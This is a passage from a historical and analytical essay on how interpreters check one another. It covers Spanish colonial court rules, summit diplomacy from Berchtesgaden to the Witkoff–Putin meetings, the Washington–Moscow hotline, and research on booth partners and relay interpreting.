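In Spanish America, few judges could have done what Rava did. *Justicia e interpretación en sociedades plurilingües* (Cunill, 2015) explains that the Crown required priests to learn Indigenous languages but never its officials, because that would have made it harder to appoint men from Spain. Complaints about interpreters began early. In 1529 the Crown forbade interpreters to take jewels, clothes or food from Indigenous people, on pain of exile and loss of property. In 1530 it told the high court of Mexico to decide whether two interpreters should act together or each should act alone.

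On September 12, 1537, the Crown ordered judges to let anyone who did not know Spanish bring a Christian friend to check whether the court's interpreters reported what the person had actually said. The Crown had heard that when Indigenous people came to sign documents, testify or confess, the interpreters added to or changed what they said, and that many had lost their cases as a result. The order applied both to people summoned by a judge and to those who came on their own to seek justice.

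The text of the order survives as the twelfth of fourteen laws on interpreters in *Leyes de Indias* (2007). Its stated purposes were to help the judge learn the truth more reliably and to make the Indigenous speakers certain that the interpreters had not left out what they said. The second purpose is unusual, since the Jewish and Islamic rules were meant to help the judge decide what to believe, not to reassure the speaker.

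The order did not require the friend to be a Spaniard. The law's heading calls him "otro ladino," and in the colonies a *ladino* was usually an Indigenous person who spoke Spanish. He did not have to interpret either. Cunill writes that the friend translated the speakers' complaints, and Sarmiento-Pérez (2016), in *Interpreting for the Inquisition*, takes the rule to allow a second interpreter alongside the court's, but the law's wording supports a narrower reading, in which the friend only listens and compares. In that role he resembles a check interpreter, though he took no oath and received no fee, and the order gave the judge no instructions for when he objected.

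It is hard to show that anyone used this right. Sarmiento-Pérez gives no example of a companion correcting an interpreter. The Crown kept the rule in its compilation of colonial law, the *Recopilación* of 1680, which shows that the rule remained in force but not that anyone used it. Cunill found that abuses were still numerous in the second half of the sixteenth century, after these orders. In 1556, for example, the archbishop of Mexico complained that Indigenous people were spending large sums on attorneys, lawyers, interpreters and scribes. His complaint was about money rather than mistranslation, so it isn't direct evidence that companions were absent or useless.

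Some people could certainly have filled the role. Cunill's *Indigenous interpreters on trial in the Spanish Empire* distinguishes the official interpreters of the royal courts from others who informally helped Indigenous people seek justice. It also shows how hard it was to separate interpreting from giving legal advice, and how much distrust shaped the work. In 1610 the Maya interpreter Hernando Uz stood trial in Yucatán for allegedly encouraging rebellion against an Indigenous governor. A friend who knew Spanish and spoke up in court could easily have looked like a troublemaker.

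Most of the other laws on interpreters dealt with honesty. Under the rules of 1563, interpreters swore to interpret everything clearly, without hiding or adding anything, and to favor neither side. They could not accept even food or drink from anyone with business before the court, and had to repay any gift sevenfold. They could not hear Indigenous litigants privately at home or draft their petitions. Another law dealt with competence. Governors had been appointing their own servants, some of whom did not know the language, so the Crown required the Indigenous council or community to examine and approve each candidate.

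The Crown demanded honesty from its interpreters but did not always pay them. Cunill (2018), in *Un mosaico de lenguas*, describes the high court's interpreters complaining in 1567 that they had received nothing for more than six years. Their salary of 200 pesos a year was supposed to come from court fines. Going unpaid for that long gave them a strong reason to accept gifts.

### Two interpreters on paper

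Some Spanish authorities called for two interpreters. According to Sarmiento-Pérez, regulations in Lima and Charcas required two when Indigenous people testified in the reviews that officials faced at the end of their terms. The Inquisition recommended two, where possible, for questioning prisoners and witnesses. In 1559 its governing council found that a prisoner in Granada had confirmed his confession with only one interpreter present, although the rules required two.

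In practice, however, most of the trials that Sarmiento-Pérez consulted had a single interpreter. Some files name several, but often because a different person interpreted at each stage, so they would not have heard one another. The tribunals in Mexico and Cartagena used more than one interpreter in trials of Indigenous and African defendants. In Sicily in 1616, a tribunal began the trial of a German named Sebastian Chine with one interpreter. When the case became complicated, at the thirteenth hearing, it brought in a second and had the confessions and replies read through both.

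By contrast, the Inquisition in the Canary Islands allowed only one interpreter. In 1715 a local commissioner appointed two for a woman who wanted to convert to Catholicism, and the inquisitor told him never to appoint more than one, in this or any other matter. Sarmiento-Pérez doesn't record a reason. Secrecy may have played a part, since everyone involved in the tribunal's business had to swear to it and a second interpreter was one more person who might talk.

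A court could employ several interpreters without having them check one another. The high court of Mexico had four in 1592, but Cunill attributes their number to the amount of business in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. The court was much less well supplied with interpreters for other languages.

### Error, bribery and invention

An interpreter may make an honest mistake, shade his words for money, or invent testimony outright. The rules offer different protection against each.

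| Rule | Honest error | Bribery | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge understands the witness | Strong, if he knows the language well | Strong, unless someone bribes the judge | Strong |
| Two interpreters | Good, unless both make the same mistake | Good, unless both have the same patron | Good, unless they agree on a story |
| One interpreter of good character | None | Depends on his honesty | Depends on his honesty |
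| A friend of the witness listens | Good for errors that hurt the witness | Good if the bribe came from the other side | Good if the invention hurts the witness |

To guard against honest error, the Jewish rule relies most on the judge, while the Islamic requirement of two interpreters relies most on the community to supply two competent people. Requiring good character doesn't prevent such errors, since an honest interpreter who has learned the wrong word will use it in good faith. The 1537 rule helps only if the friend's Spanish is good enough for legal terms, which nobody tested.

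When interpreters can be bribed, the choice of the second listener can matter more than the number. In the early 1540s Lorenzo de Tejada, a judge of the high court of Mexico, bought land from Indigenous owners or exchanged land with them. Four of the court's interpreters took part in these deals, and three received land grants for favoring his interests. Appointing two of them, or all four, would have given Tejada more helpers without protecting the owners. A judge who knew the language would not have protected them either, because the judge was the one who profited. A friend the owners had chosen themselves might at least have warned them.

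The interpreters' backgrounds were a wider reason to want someone from outside the court. Of the 22 high court interpreters whose origins Cunill could establish, 18 were conquistadors or their descendants. She notes that this class's interests were generally opposed to those of the Indigenous population, but leaves open how far this affected their interpreting.

The friend a witness brought did not protect the other side, as a case from 1583 suggests. The lawyer Francisco de Herrera told the high court that a man who had interpreted for the villagers of Atuyaquillo in a land dispute did not know their language, Mixtec, and was using a false name. According to Herrera, the villagers had paid the man and his father, a court official, 140 pesos for their support. Herrera represented the villagers' opponent, so this is only an accusation. But if it was true, the interpreter was inventing testimony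 that helped the witnesses, and any friend they brought would have had good reason to let him continue. A judge who knew Mixtec, or an honest second interpreter, would have noticed within a sentence or two.

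## Why do delegations bring their own interpreters to summits?

Each delegation normally brings its own interpreter to a summit, so that one interpreter listens while the other renders each sentence. The Spanish order of 1537 provided a similar check by letting a witness bring a friend to listen to the court's interpreter. Some leaders have left their own interpreter out, usually for secrecy. They then depended on the other government for the wording of the conversation, and often for the record of it.

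### How two interpreters divide the work

When an American president meets a Russian one, each interpreter usually translates his own principal's words. The Russian president speaks for a minute or so and pauses, and the Russian interpreter translates what he said into English from notes. The American interpreter then translates the American president's reply into Russian. This is consecutive interpreting, the usual method at summits. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of talks in Moscow in April 1972, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, tells the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the president once tried simultaneous interpreting through earphones. Nixon's staff threw the machine out after five minutes, Kissinger says, because it made the president nervous.

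An interpreter who speaks for his own principal can prepare for what the principal is likely to say. Harry Obst, who interpreted German for seven American presidents, had to read the same briefing papers as the president, according to KPBS's *Trump's Recently Disclosed Putin Conversation Is 'Nixon All Over Again'*. Before Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went to Pyongyang in 2000 to discuss North Korea's missiles, her interpreter, Tong Kim, read secret briefs and a dozen books on nuclear bombs, according to MPR News' *The pressures of being an interpreter at a high-stakes summit*. He had also learned to speak with a North Korean accent, because his hosts did not like his South Korean one.

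The drawback of this custom is that each interpreter has to work into a foreign language. In most United Nations booths, interpreters work into their native language instead. If summits did the same, the American interpreter would put the Russian president's words into English. The English would probably sound more natural, and the American president would hear the other side through someone he trusts. But the Russian interpreter would be speaking for the American president without having seen the American briefing papers.

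Under either custom, the second interpreter compares the original speech with the interpretation. He can also follow what the other delegation's members say among themselves. In the Program on Negotiation's *Dear Negotiation Coach*, Sanda Kaufman, a professor of planning who has worked as an interpreter, describes interpreting between an American businessman and foreign officials who owed him money for pig vaccines. The officials talked openly in front of her about how to avoid paying, perhaps because she came from their country. She translated all of it for the businessman in a flat tone, and he broke off the talks and got help from American officials.

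Obst sometimes helped with the substance too. When Ronald Reagan confused two arms agreements late in his presidency, Obst whispered that they were discussing SALT II, not SALT I. But an interpreter with little to do can lose concentration. In one meeting with Jimmy Carter, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt spoke such good English that Obst was barely needed. Obst admitted he was half asleep when Schmidt suddenly asked him for the English word for chicken feed.

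An interpreter who hears a mistake can offer his colleague the right word or quietly tell his own principal, who then raises it. A principal who knows the language can also object directly. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary in the late 1920s, often corrected the interpreters in Geneva, and the German interpreter Paul Schmidt later admitted that Chamberlain had been right when correcting him.

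Interpreters sometimes change a speaker's words in ways that don't need correcting. When Reagan welcomed Mikhail Gorbachev to the White House in 1987, he called the two countries "adversaries." The Russian word for "adversaries" resembles a word for "disgusting," so Reagan's interpreter, Dimitry Zarechnak, used the word for "competitors" instead. A Soviet interpreter who noticed would have had little reason to restore the harsher word.

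After the meeting, each interpreter often uses their notes to write an account of the conversation for their government, unless a separate note-taker does it. They have to write it soon. Kaufman cites an interpreter who told National Public Radio that nobody else could read her shorthand and that she would probably forget a conversation within days. Two records are better than one because each has predictable gaps. The historian David Reynolds, who compared the records of several meetings, writes in *Summits* that note-takers tended to skip familiar points, often their own leader's, and rarely described anyone's tone.

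### Korchilov's slip

In 1990, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush were discussing Open Skies, a proposal to let each country fly over the other's territory to check that it was keeping arms control agreements. The Americans wanted the inspecting country to supply the aircraft, and the Soviets wanted the inspected country to supply it. When Gorbachev restated the Soviet position, his interpreter, Igor Korchilov, mistakenly said that the "verifying" party would provide the aircraft, instead of the "verified" party.

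Korchilov's mistake made Gorbachev appear to give in. According to MPR News, everyone in the Cabinet Room froze and turned to look at Korchilov, and Gorbachev quickly denied saying it. Gorbachev knew little English, so he was probably reacting to the Americans' surprise or to a colleague. People noticed the slip because it reversed a position they all knew. If Korchilov had got a new figure wrong, nobody would have had reason to look surprised, and only someone who had understood the Russian could have caught it.

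The mistake favored the Americans, so their interpreter had less reason than the Soviets to point it out. But the Americans could not have gained much by keeping quiet, because the Soviets would have found the mistake as soon as they read a draft of the agreement, and would then have trusted the Americans less.

The correction took seconds, and Korchilov apologized to both leaders afterward. Bush told him that at least he had not started World War III, and Gorbachev said that only people who do nothing make no mistakes. Their reactions probably helped later meetings too, because an interpreter is more willing to admit a mistake if he does not expect it to end his career.

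### Schmidt at Berchtesgaden

On September 15, 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Adolf Hitler at Berchtesgaden to prevent a war over the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where about three million Germans lived. They talked for three hours, and the only other person in the room was Paul Schmidt, the German foreign ministry's chief interpreter. According to Phillips, in *Eighty years ago, Chamberlain's visit to Berchtesgaden starts a process*, this arrangement kept the talk "personal," but nobody in the British party knew German well enough to interpret anyway. Chamberlain's government had left the Foreign Office's German speakers behind because too many of them had doubts about appeasing Hitler.

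Schmidt was a better choice than most. In *Interpreter to Stresemann and Hitler*, a review of his memoirs, the historian Wiskemann (1950) notes that foreign statesmen, above all Aristide Briand of France, had trusted him since the 1920s. She still found it incredible that any foreign politician would put himself at the mercy of one of Hitler's servants. There is no sign that Schmidt mistranslated anything at Berchtesgaden. But the next day he was one of four German officials who told Chamberlain's adviser Horace Wilson what a good impression the prime minister had made on Hitler. Chamberlain was delighted and repeated some of the praise in a letter to his sisters.

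The written record caused more trouble than the interpreting. Schmidt often wrote the official minutes of the conversations he interpreted, but the Germans would not give Chamberlain the minutes of this one. Wiskemann blames Hitler. By Schmidt's account, Hitler cut key passages from the minutes of his meetings or forbade anyone to make a record.

The National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938* (2008) reproduces parts of the notes Chamberlain made himself. In them, Hitler says he is ready to risk a world war rather than let the matter drag on. Chamberlain asks whether the Sudeten Germans are all that Hitler wants, and says he personally has no objection in principle to separating them from Czechoslovakia. But Chamberlain could write down only Schmidt's English version of Hitler's words, so he could not use his notes to check Schmidt. He also had no British witness to the exact terms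 of his own concession. Historians can now compare his notes with the German minutes, which were in print by 1950.

Even a perfect translation by a British interpreter would not have protected Chamberlain from Hitler's lie that three hundred Sudeten Germans had been killed.

A week later, Chamberlain went to Godesberg for a second meeting and took Ivone Kirkpatrick, a German-speaking diplomat from the Berlin embassy. Wiskemann says being refused the minutes had provoked him to bring Kirkpatrick. Kirkpatrick was also useful outside the meeting. When one of the officials who had flattered Chamberlain through Wilson tried the same thing on Kirkpatrick, he told the man it was nonsense.

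Some principals do without an interpreter because they know the other language, but they may then miss something themselves. On the night of August 30, 1939, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, read Germany's proposals on Poland aloud to the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, and refused to give him the document. Schmidt was there to take the record but did not interpret, because Henderson preferred to speak German. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, Schmidt testifies that Henderson's German was fairly good but that he could miss things when excited, and that both men were extremely nervous that night. Schmidt looked at Henderson, hoping he would ask for a translation, but Henderson did not ask. Schmidt had planned to give it at dictation speed so that Henderson could write down the terms for London. Ribbentrop's own lawyer had called Schmidt as a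 witness, and Schmidt had reason to present himself as helpful, so his account of his intentions deserves some caution.

### Nixon, Sukhodrev and Freeman

Nixon habitually left out his own interpreters. He and Kissinger relied on the other side's, using Viktor Sukhodrev in talks with the Soviets and Ji Chaozhu and Nancy Tang in talks with the Chinese. Baigorri-Jalón and Fernández-Sánchez, in *Understanding High-level Interpreting in the Cold War*, call this risky because the two Americans could not judge whether the interpreters rendered their words accurately.

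Kissinger called such criticism nonsensical. In his memoirs he wrote that three of his own staff knew Russian, that several of Brezhnev's advisers knew English, and that several people would help Sukhodrev if he had trouble with a phrase. This is a good answer for some meetings. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of the Russian speakers Kissinger named, was at the talks in April 1972, so the Americans had someone who could follow both languages, though he had other work to do.

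The meetings that Nixon held alone were an exception. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, Brezhnev insisted on seeing him without Kissinger. Nixon took no interpreter and dictated no record, although he told Kissinger afterward what had happened. Kissinger wrote that he found the practice irksome now that it excluded him too.

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev spent 55 minutes in the Oval Office with only Sukhodrev present. Nixon never told Kissinger about the conversation, and the editors of the American diplomatic papers found no written record of it. Obst said that there was no American record of such meetings, but Nixon was secretly taping his office and recorded this one. The Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* is the editors' transcript of the tape.

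Much of the talk was friendly and harmless, but the two men also settled on a way to refer to their planned agreement on preventing nuclear war without alerting the press. Brezhnev praised loyalty to a gentleman's agreement "without setting down anything on paper." If they had later disagreed about an unwritten agreement, the only witness would have been Sukhodrev, who worked for Brezhnev.

The transcript also suggests that Sukhodrev did more than translate. When Brezhnev invited Nixon to visit Moscow in 1974, Nixon asked, "For the election?" Sukhodrev replied, "Yeah, pretty much." Nixon then said that Brezhnev would come back to Washington in 1975, and Sukhodrev told him that this was what Brezhnev was talking about. Coders in the hospital studies would have counted such replies as answering for someone else. Sukhodrev may have asked Brezhnev first. An American interpreter in the room would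 have known whether he did, but the transcript is only in English and marks many passages as unclear.

Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 followed the same pattern. He brought a senior American interpreter, the diplomat Chas Freeman. But he went unexpectedly to see Mao Zedong and took nobody from the State Department, according to ADST's *The Interpreter Who Said to No to President Nixon* (2013), which is taken from Freeman's oral history.

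That evening a White House aide told Freeman to interpret the president's banquet toast and insisted that no text existed. Freeman had written the first draft and, as he recalls in AFSA's *1970s—Nixon Goes to China*, knew that somebody had since added lines of Mao's poetry. He refused to make up a Chinese version of them in front of the Chinese leadership. The aide then took the text out of his pocket and gave it to the Chinese, and Ji interpreted the toast after consulting Freeman on several points. Freeman spent the banquet at the head table, interpreting for the other Americans while Nixon glared at him. Nixon apologized two days later with tears in his eyes.

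### Trump and Witkoff with Putin

In July 2017 Donald Trump talked with Vladimir Putin at a dinner during the G20 summit in Hamburg, with only Putin's interpreter present. The White House, which disclosed the conversation later, said that each couple could bring one interpreter and that Trump's spoke Japanese. The seating plan, rather than a wish for secrecy, may therefore explain why Trump had no Russian interpreter of his own. Zarechnak told National Public Radio that no president since Nixon had done without his own interpreter in such a situation. According to the Program on Negotiation, Trump also met Putin briefly without an American interpreter at a later G20 summit in Buenos Aires.

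The arrangement favored Putin, who understands English. Like Rava with the foreigners in his court, he could follow Trump's words and check his own interpreter's translation of them. Trump could not do the same with Putin's. Kaufman points out that someone who understands the original can also think about a reply during the translation.

Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer who became Trump's envoy to Putin, does not speak Russian. He met Putin several times in 2025. On May 10 NBC News reported, citing one American and two Western officials, that he had relied on Kremlin interpreters in these meetings instead of bringing his own, which broke with normal practice (summarized in Fenbert, 2025, *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*). One of the Western officials complained that Witkoff could not know what the Russians were saying to each other.

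Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, called this "a very bad idea." He speaks Russian and has heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings, and he said that "the language is never the same." Two honest interpreters will also choose different words, so this doesn't prove that the Kremlin's interpreters distort anything, but Witkoff heard only one of at least two possible versions. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, replied that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols in coordination with the State Department," but did not say who had interpreted.

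The confusion over Russia's terms came three months later, after Witkoff met Putin on August 6. The next day, he briefed European leaders by phone. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff misunderstood Putin's Ukraine land swap offer, left European leaders 'startled'* (2025), which summarizes a Reuters report, he told them Russia would withdraw from the Ukrainian regions of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia if Ukraine gave up all of Donetsk and Luhansk. This startled many on the call, because the Kremlin had always demanded all four regions. In another call on August 8, Witkoff said Putin had not offered to withdraw.

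News organizations have given different accounts of what Putin proposed. Meduza's *U.S. incorrectly believed Putin was willing to return occupied parts of Kherson* collects versions from *The Washington Post*, Axios and the German newspaper *Bild*.

| Report | What Putin proposed for Kherson and Zaporizhzhia | What the other side understood |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | No withdrawal | Witkoff said Russia would withdraw |
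| *The Washington Post* | A halt to the fighting | The Americans thought Russia would withdraw |
| Axios | A freeze at current positions | Some leaders on a later call thought Putin had dropped his claims |
| *Bild* | A "peaceful withdrawal" by Ukraine | Witkoff thought Russia would withdraw |

If *Bild* is right, the misunderstanding was about whose troops would leave. An interpreter could cause that mistake by leaving out one word, but a listener hoping for good news could also mishear the offer. In the other versions, Witkoff or his colleagues may have heard the right words but drawn the wrong conclusion. None of these accounts reports a mistake by an interpreter, and NBC's report was about earlier meetings.

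Reuters instead pointed to the absence of a State Department note-taker, which left the Americans without a record of Putin's proposals. Whatever caused the confusion, the missing record explains why it lasted until August 8. With notes from the meeting, Witkoff could have checked the terms before he briefed the Europeans. An American interpreter might have both noticed the misunderstanding and written down the terms.

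### The case for a single interpreter

Leaders who leave their own interpreter out usually do so because they fear leaks. Freeman said that Nixon preferred the other side's interpreters because they would not talk to the American press or to Congress. Obst said that Nixon and Kissinger also wanted to keep their discussions from Secretary of State William Rogers, and a State Department interpreter worked for Rogers. The Soviets encouraged this secrecy. In April 1972 Brezhnev joked to Kissinger that American safes had holes in them and that the State Department might need one big patch. Kissinger promised that only the president would see the record.

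This kind of secrecy hides the conversation only from one's own side. Sukhodrev was both interpreter and note-taker for the Soviets in April 1972, so Brezhnev's government had a full account of talks that the American secretary of state knew little about. Nixon found that acceptable. The arrangement makes less sense for a leader who only wants to avoid newspaper stories, because the other government can leak too, and he will have no record to contradict its version.

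Zarechnak, an American interpreter, remembered that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, once asked to have him as the only interpreter at a discussion. Shevardnadze evidently trusted Zarechnak more than whoever might read a Soviet interpreter's report.

A government can also keep a meeting secret while bringing its own interpreter. In December 1983, Vice President Bush flew to El Salvador to confront its military commanders about death squads. Only a handful of American officials knew about the meeting, but he took Stephanie van Reigersberg, who headed the State Department's interpreting division. A leader who worries about the written record can suppress it and still have an interpreter to protect against mistranslation. After meeting Putin in 2017, Trump took away his interpreter's notes and told her not to discuss what had been said.

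Some people then wanted Congress to subpoena the interpreter's notes. Kaufman opposed this because principals would stop trusting interpreters to keep their conversations confidential. They would then probably hold more meetings like the one in the Oval Office in 1973, without an American interpreter to take notes or check the other side's interpreter.

Rapport is a weaker reason for leaders to go without their own interpreter. Nixon and Brezhnev got on well with only Sukhodrev in the room, chatting about their children and Brezhnev's cigarette box, which had a time lock. But Bush and Gorbachev joked about Korchilov's mistake after a meeting full of officials. Rapport can also mislead. Reynolds writes that Chamberlain came home believing Hitler was a man of his word and based his policy on that judgment. He also argues that shutting other officials out hurt Nixon and Kissinger, while Reagan's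 agreements with Gorbachev lasted longer because diplomats on both sides had worked on them. His argument concerns advisers in general, so it supports bringing an interpreter only indirectly.

The best argument against bringing one's own interpreter is that the other side's may be better. Sukhodrev went to school in London as a child, Tang was born in Brooklyn, and Ji lived in the United States from the age of nine until he was about twenty-one. Freeman had never interpreted outside a classroom before the trip to Beijing. Bringing one's own interpreter can even make things worse. When Carter visited Poland in 1977, his interpreter turned "when I left the United States" into "when I abandoned the United States," and the Americans replaced him by the second day.

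Skill protects against honest mistakes, but the other side's interpreter still answers to the other government. The Chinese authorities purged Ji or sent him for "reeducation" four times, so he had good reason to avoid displeasing his superiors. At the Beijing banquet, Ji interpreted the toast because he was much more experienced than Freeman, who answered his questions beforehand and sat close enough to hear the interpretation. A delegation with a weak interpreter can similarly let the other side's interpreter do the talking while its own listens and takes notes. The delegation then has a check and a record without any loss of quality, and the only added drawback is that one more person knows what was said in secret.

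### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Leaders can also avoid interpreters by writing to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which used a pair of teleprinter links rather than a telephone. Washington sends its messages in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translates them.

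Each government therefore relies on its own translators to understand the other. They work into their native language, have no reason to help the sender, and can reread a difficult phrase. The original also stays on paper, so another translator can check the first one's work in minutes. On June 10, 1967, during the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Union might take action, "including military." Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was with Johnson in Washington, read the Russian text to make sure that "military" was the right translation. In a conversation with a single interpreter, nobody could have gone back to the original word.

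In written exchanges, the sender cannot see how the other side reacts. In 1990 the frozen faces around the table helped reveal Korchilov's slip at once. In 1967 Johnson's first message on the hotline addressed the Soviet premier as "Comrade Kosygin," because the American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address him. The Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them, and the Americans learned of this only later. Exchanging written messages is also slower than talking, and leaders may be less willing to try out a concession if it will stay on file.

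A meeting can still use the most useful part of the method if each side hands over its main proposal in its own language before anyone leaves. Rubruck similarly advised Louis IX's future ambassadors to get the Mongols' answers in writing. In 1939 Ribbentrop refused to hand over Germany's terms, so Henderson had to reconstruct them from memory. If Putin had given Witkoff a written proposal in Russian on August 6, 2025, a State Department translator could have settled, before the call with the Europeans, whose troops were supposed to withdraw.

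## Do pairs and chains of interpreters catch errors or add them?

The two interpreters at a summit work for different governments. Interpreters who share a conference booth work for the same employer, and they work in pairs mainly because simultaneous interpreting is too tiring for one person to do for long. In relay interpreting, interpreters form a chain in which one works from another's output.

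### Sharing a long session

Partners in a booth usually switch every twenty to thirty minutes. The partner who isn't interpreting looks up terms, finds the document the speaker is quoting, and writes down names and figures where the other can see them. Interpreters have found no better way to get figures right than having a partner write them down.

The interpreter's partner can also help correct mistakes. Suppose a speaker says that a budget rose by fifteen million, and the interpreter says fifty. The partner writes "15" on a pad and points to it. The interpreter finishes the sentence, then corrects the figure aloud, so the listeners get the right number within seconds. The partner does not normally switch on her own microphone, because two voices would confuse people, so the interpreter who made the mistake decides whether to correct it. A monitor with the power to correct mistakes does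 not need the interpreter's agreement.

A partner catches only some errors because she can't rest and listen at the same time. If she follows every sentence, she starts her own turn tired, and if she reads ahead for the next speech, she hears little of this one. A partner who would catch 70 percent of serious errors while listening, but listens only half the time, would catch 35 percent overall. The two interpreters have often prepared from the same glossary, so she won't object to a wrong term in it. She may also hesitate to correct a senior colleague who could recommend her for the next job.

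Taking turns prevents errors even if the second interpreter catches none. In the pilot study *Prolonged turns in interpreting*, Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac (1998) had a handful of professional interpreters work without relief until they felt they could no longer deliver acceptable quality, while the researchers scored their errors and measured their stress. Errors became steadily more frequent during the first half hour. Most of the interpreters then continued for about another half hour, apparently unaware that they were getting worse. The researchers concluded that working for longer than about thirty minutes risks a decline in quality, which they attributed to a mixture of psychological and physiological causes.

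This study is too small to set the length of a safe turn to the minute, and it included no pairs, so it doesn't measure how many errors a team avoids. But if tired interpreters misjudge their own work, partners should switch at fixed times instead of waiting until one of them asks for relief. The right interval also depends on the setting. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003) reports a controlled experiment in which interpreters working away from the meeting tired faster and their quality fell sooner, so a turn that is safe in the room may be too long on a video link.

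### What a chain loses

The pivot is the first interpreter in a relay, whose version the others translate. When a Czech minister speaks at an EU meeting, for example, the pivot may translate the speech into English, and the Finnish interpreter may then translate the English into Finnish. Válková (2018), in *Relay interpreting*, points out that most pivots serve both ordinary listeners and other interpreters. An English-speaking delegate may be happy with a smooth summary, but the Finnish interpreter needs every figure and every reservation.

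Suppose the minister says, "We can accept nearly all of the fishing quotas." The pivot, in a hurry, says, "We can accept the fishing quotas," and the Finnish interpreter translates that perfectly. The Finnish delegate now believes the Czechs have no objections.

The Finnish interpreter can't restore "nearly all", however good she is. The English sentence would have been the same if the minister had accepted every quota, and only someone who understood the Czech can tell the two cases apart. If she remembers that the minister complained about cod an hour ago, she might guess that something is missing. But if she guesses wrong, she adds a reservation the minister never made.

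A chain can also remove signs that an interpreter is unsure. The pivot may hesitate before a figure, which would warn an attentive listener that the figure is doubtful. If the Finnish interpreter waits for the end of the phrase and then delivers it fluently, her listeners hear the figure without that warning.

### Experiments on relay

Jennifer Mackintosh compared relay with direct interpreting in a 1983 master's thesis at the University of London. Válková describes the experiment in detail. Mackintosh recruited eight members of the International Association of Conference Interpreters and two candidates for membership, and grouped them into five pairs, each with one native speaker of English and one of French. A week beforehand, she told them the speeches would come from a European Parliament debate on fisheries.

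The French speaker in each pair interpreted an English speech into French, and the English speaker, hearing only the French, interpreted it back into English. They then did the reverse with a French speech. Mackintosh divided each original into units of meaning worth one point each, and impartial judges compared the direct and relay versions with the original. The relay versions did not lose significantly more meaning than the direct ones.

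This is surprising, since the second interpreter can rarely restore what the first has dropped. One reason may be that the second interpreter's job is easier, because the pivot has already rearranged long sentences, chosen between the meanings of ambiguous words and worked out what pronouns refer to. Mackintosh suggested that these difficulties, along with names and figures, cause most of the losses in the first link but affect the second less. The second interpreter struggles more with problems the pivot introduces, such as vague general terms and weak connections between ideas.

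The experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss. If pivots convey 80 percent of the points in a speech and the second interpreters convey 95 percent of what they hear, the relay version has 76 percent of the points. A comparison of five pairs could easily miss that difference of four percentage points. The conditions were favorable, with experienced interpreters, two languages that share much of their vocabulary, and a week's notice of the subject.

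Counting points also gives every loss the same weight. "Nearly all" might be worth one point, the same as a polite remark about the chairman. Mackintosh found that the relay versions had changed in quality even where the totals were similar. If "although" becomes "and," for example, listeners still get the facts but miss how the speaker's argument connects them.

Válková applied Mackintosh's categories to another pair of languages, Czech and English. She had recent graduates of an interpreting program turn English versions of Czech speeches back into Czech. The speeches came from EU meetings between 2014 and 2016, and the institutions' own interpreters had produced the English. She added several trouble spots to Mackintosh's list, including unfamiliar concepts, phrases embedded in other phrases, and words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. Her design can't show how much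 damage relay does by itself, because the second interpreters were much less experienced than the first.

In *Relay interpreting*, Pöchhacker calls the state of research on the subject "regrettably modest." The experiments don't support any general figure for the damage a relay does, but they suggest that a competent second link adds less than one might fear, and that the pivot's performance matters most.

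### How the EU and the UN limit relay

Interpreters have long disliked relay. In *Relay in interpreter training*, Bowen and Bowen (1986) noted that its use kept growing despite strong recommendations against using it systematically, because international meetings kept adding languages. The EU's 11 official languages in 2000 made 110 directions of interpreting, and today's 24 make 552, so an interpreter for a direction such as Maltese into Finnish can't be found for every committee meeting. According to Válková, relay was already standard procedure in the European Commission's 11-language meetings by 2000.

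The EU therefore tries to keep the chain short. EU interpreters mostly work into their native language, but for less widely known languages the institutions also use *retour*, in which interpreters work from their native language into a foreign one. A Czech interpreter puts the minister's speech into English, and the other booths work from her English. Otherwise, the Finnish booth might have to work from a French version based on the English. Interpreters call that a double relay and try hard to avoid it. The drawback of *retour* is that the interpreter whose words reach the most people is speaking a foreign language. But she is less likely to misunderstand the Czech, and nobody later in the chain could correct a misunderstanding.

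The United Nations has only six official languages and needs relay mainly for Chinese and Arabic. Its English, French, Russian and Spanish booths normally have two interpreters each, who work into the language of the booth. The Chinese and Arabic booths have three, who work in both directions. When a delegate speaks Chinese, the Chinese booth produces English or French, and interpreters in other booths who don't know Chinese interpret from that version.

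### Chains and parallel routes

A booth on relay can sometimes choose between two pivots, one speaking English and the other French. An interpreter can switch if the English is poor, but she can't compare the two versions sentence by sentence because she can listen to only one at a time.

Comparing two interpreters' versions makes errors much easier to detect. Suppose again that each interpreter gets 5 percent of sentences wrong, and that their errors are independent, which is optimistic. If the two work in a chain, nearly 10 percent of sentences reach the listener with an error, and nothing marks them as wrong. If both work directly from the original, they make just as many errors, but a disagreement between their versions usually reveals them.

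| Arrangement | Sentences in which someone makes an error | Sentences in which no correct version arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 5% | 5% |
| Two in a chain | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Two working separately from the original | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two separate chains of two | 18.5% | about 1% |

Even two chains of interpreters are safer than a single good interpreter if somebody compares their versions. But the two chains disagree on more than one sentence in six, which would make a meeting very slow. The figures also apply only if the chains have no interpreter in common, because a shared interpreter's errors appear in both versions.

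### Nerchinsk, 1689

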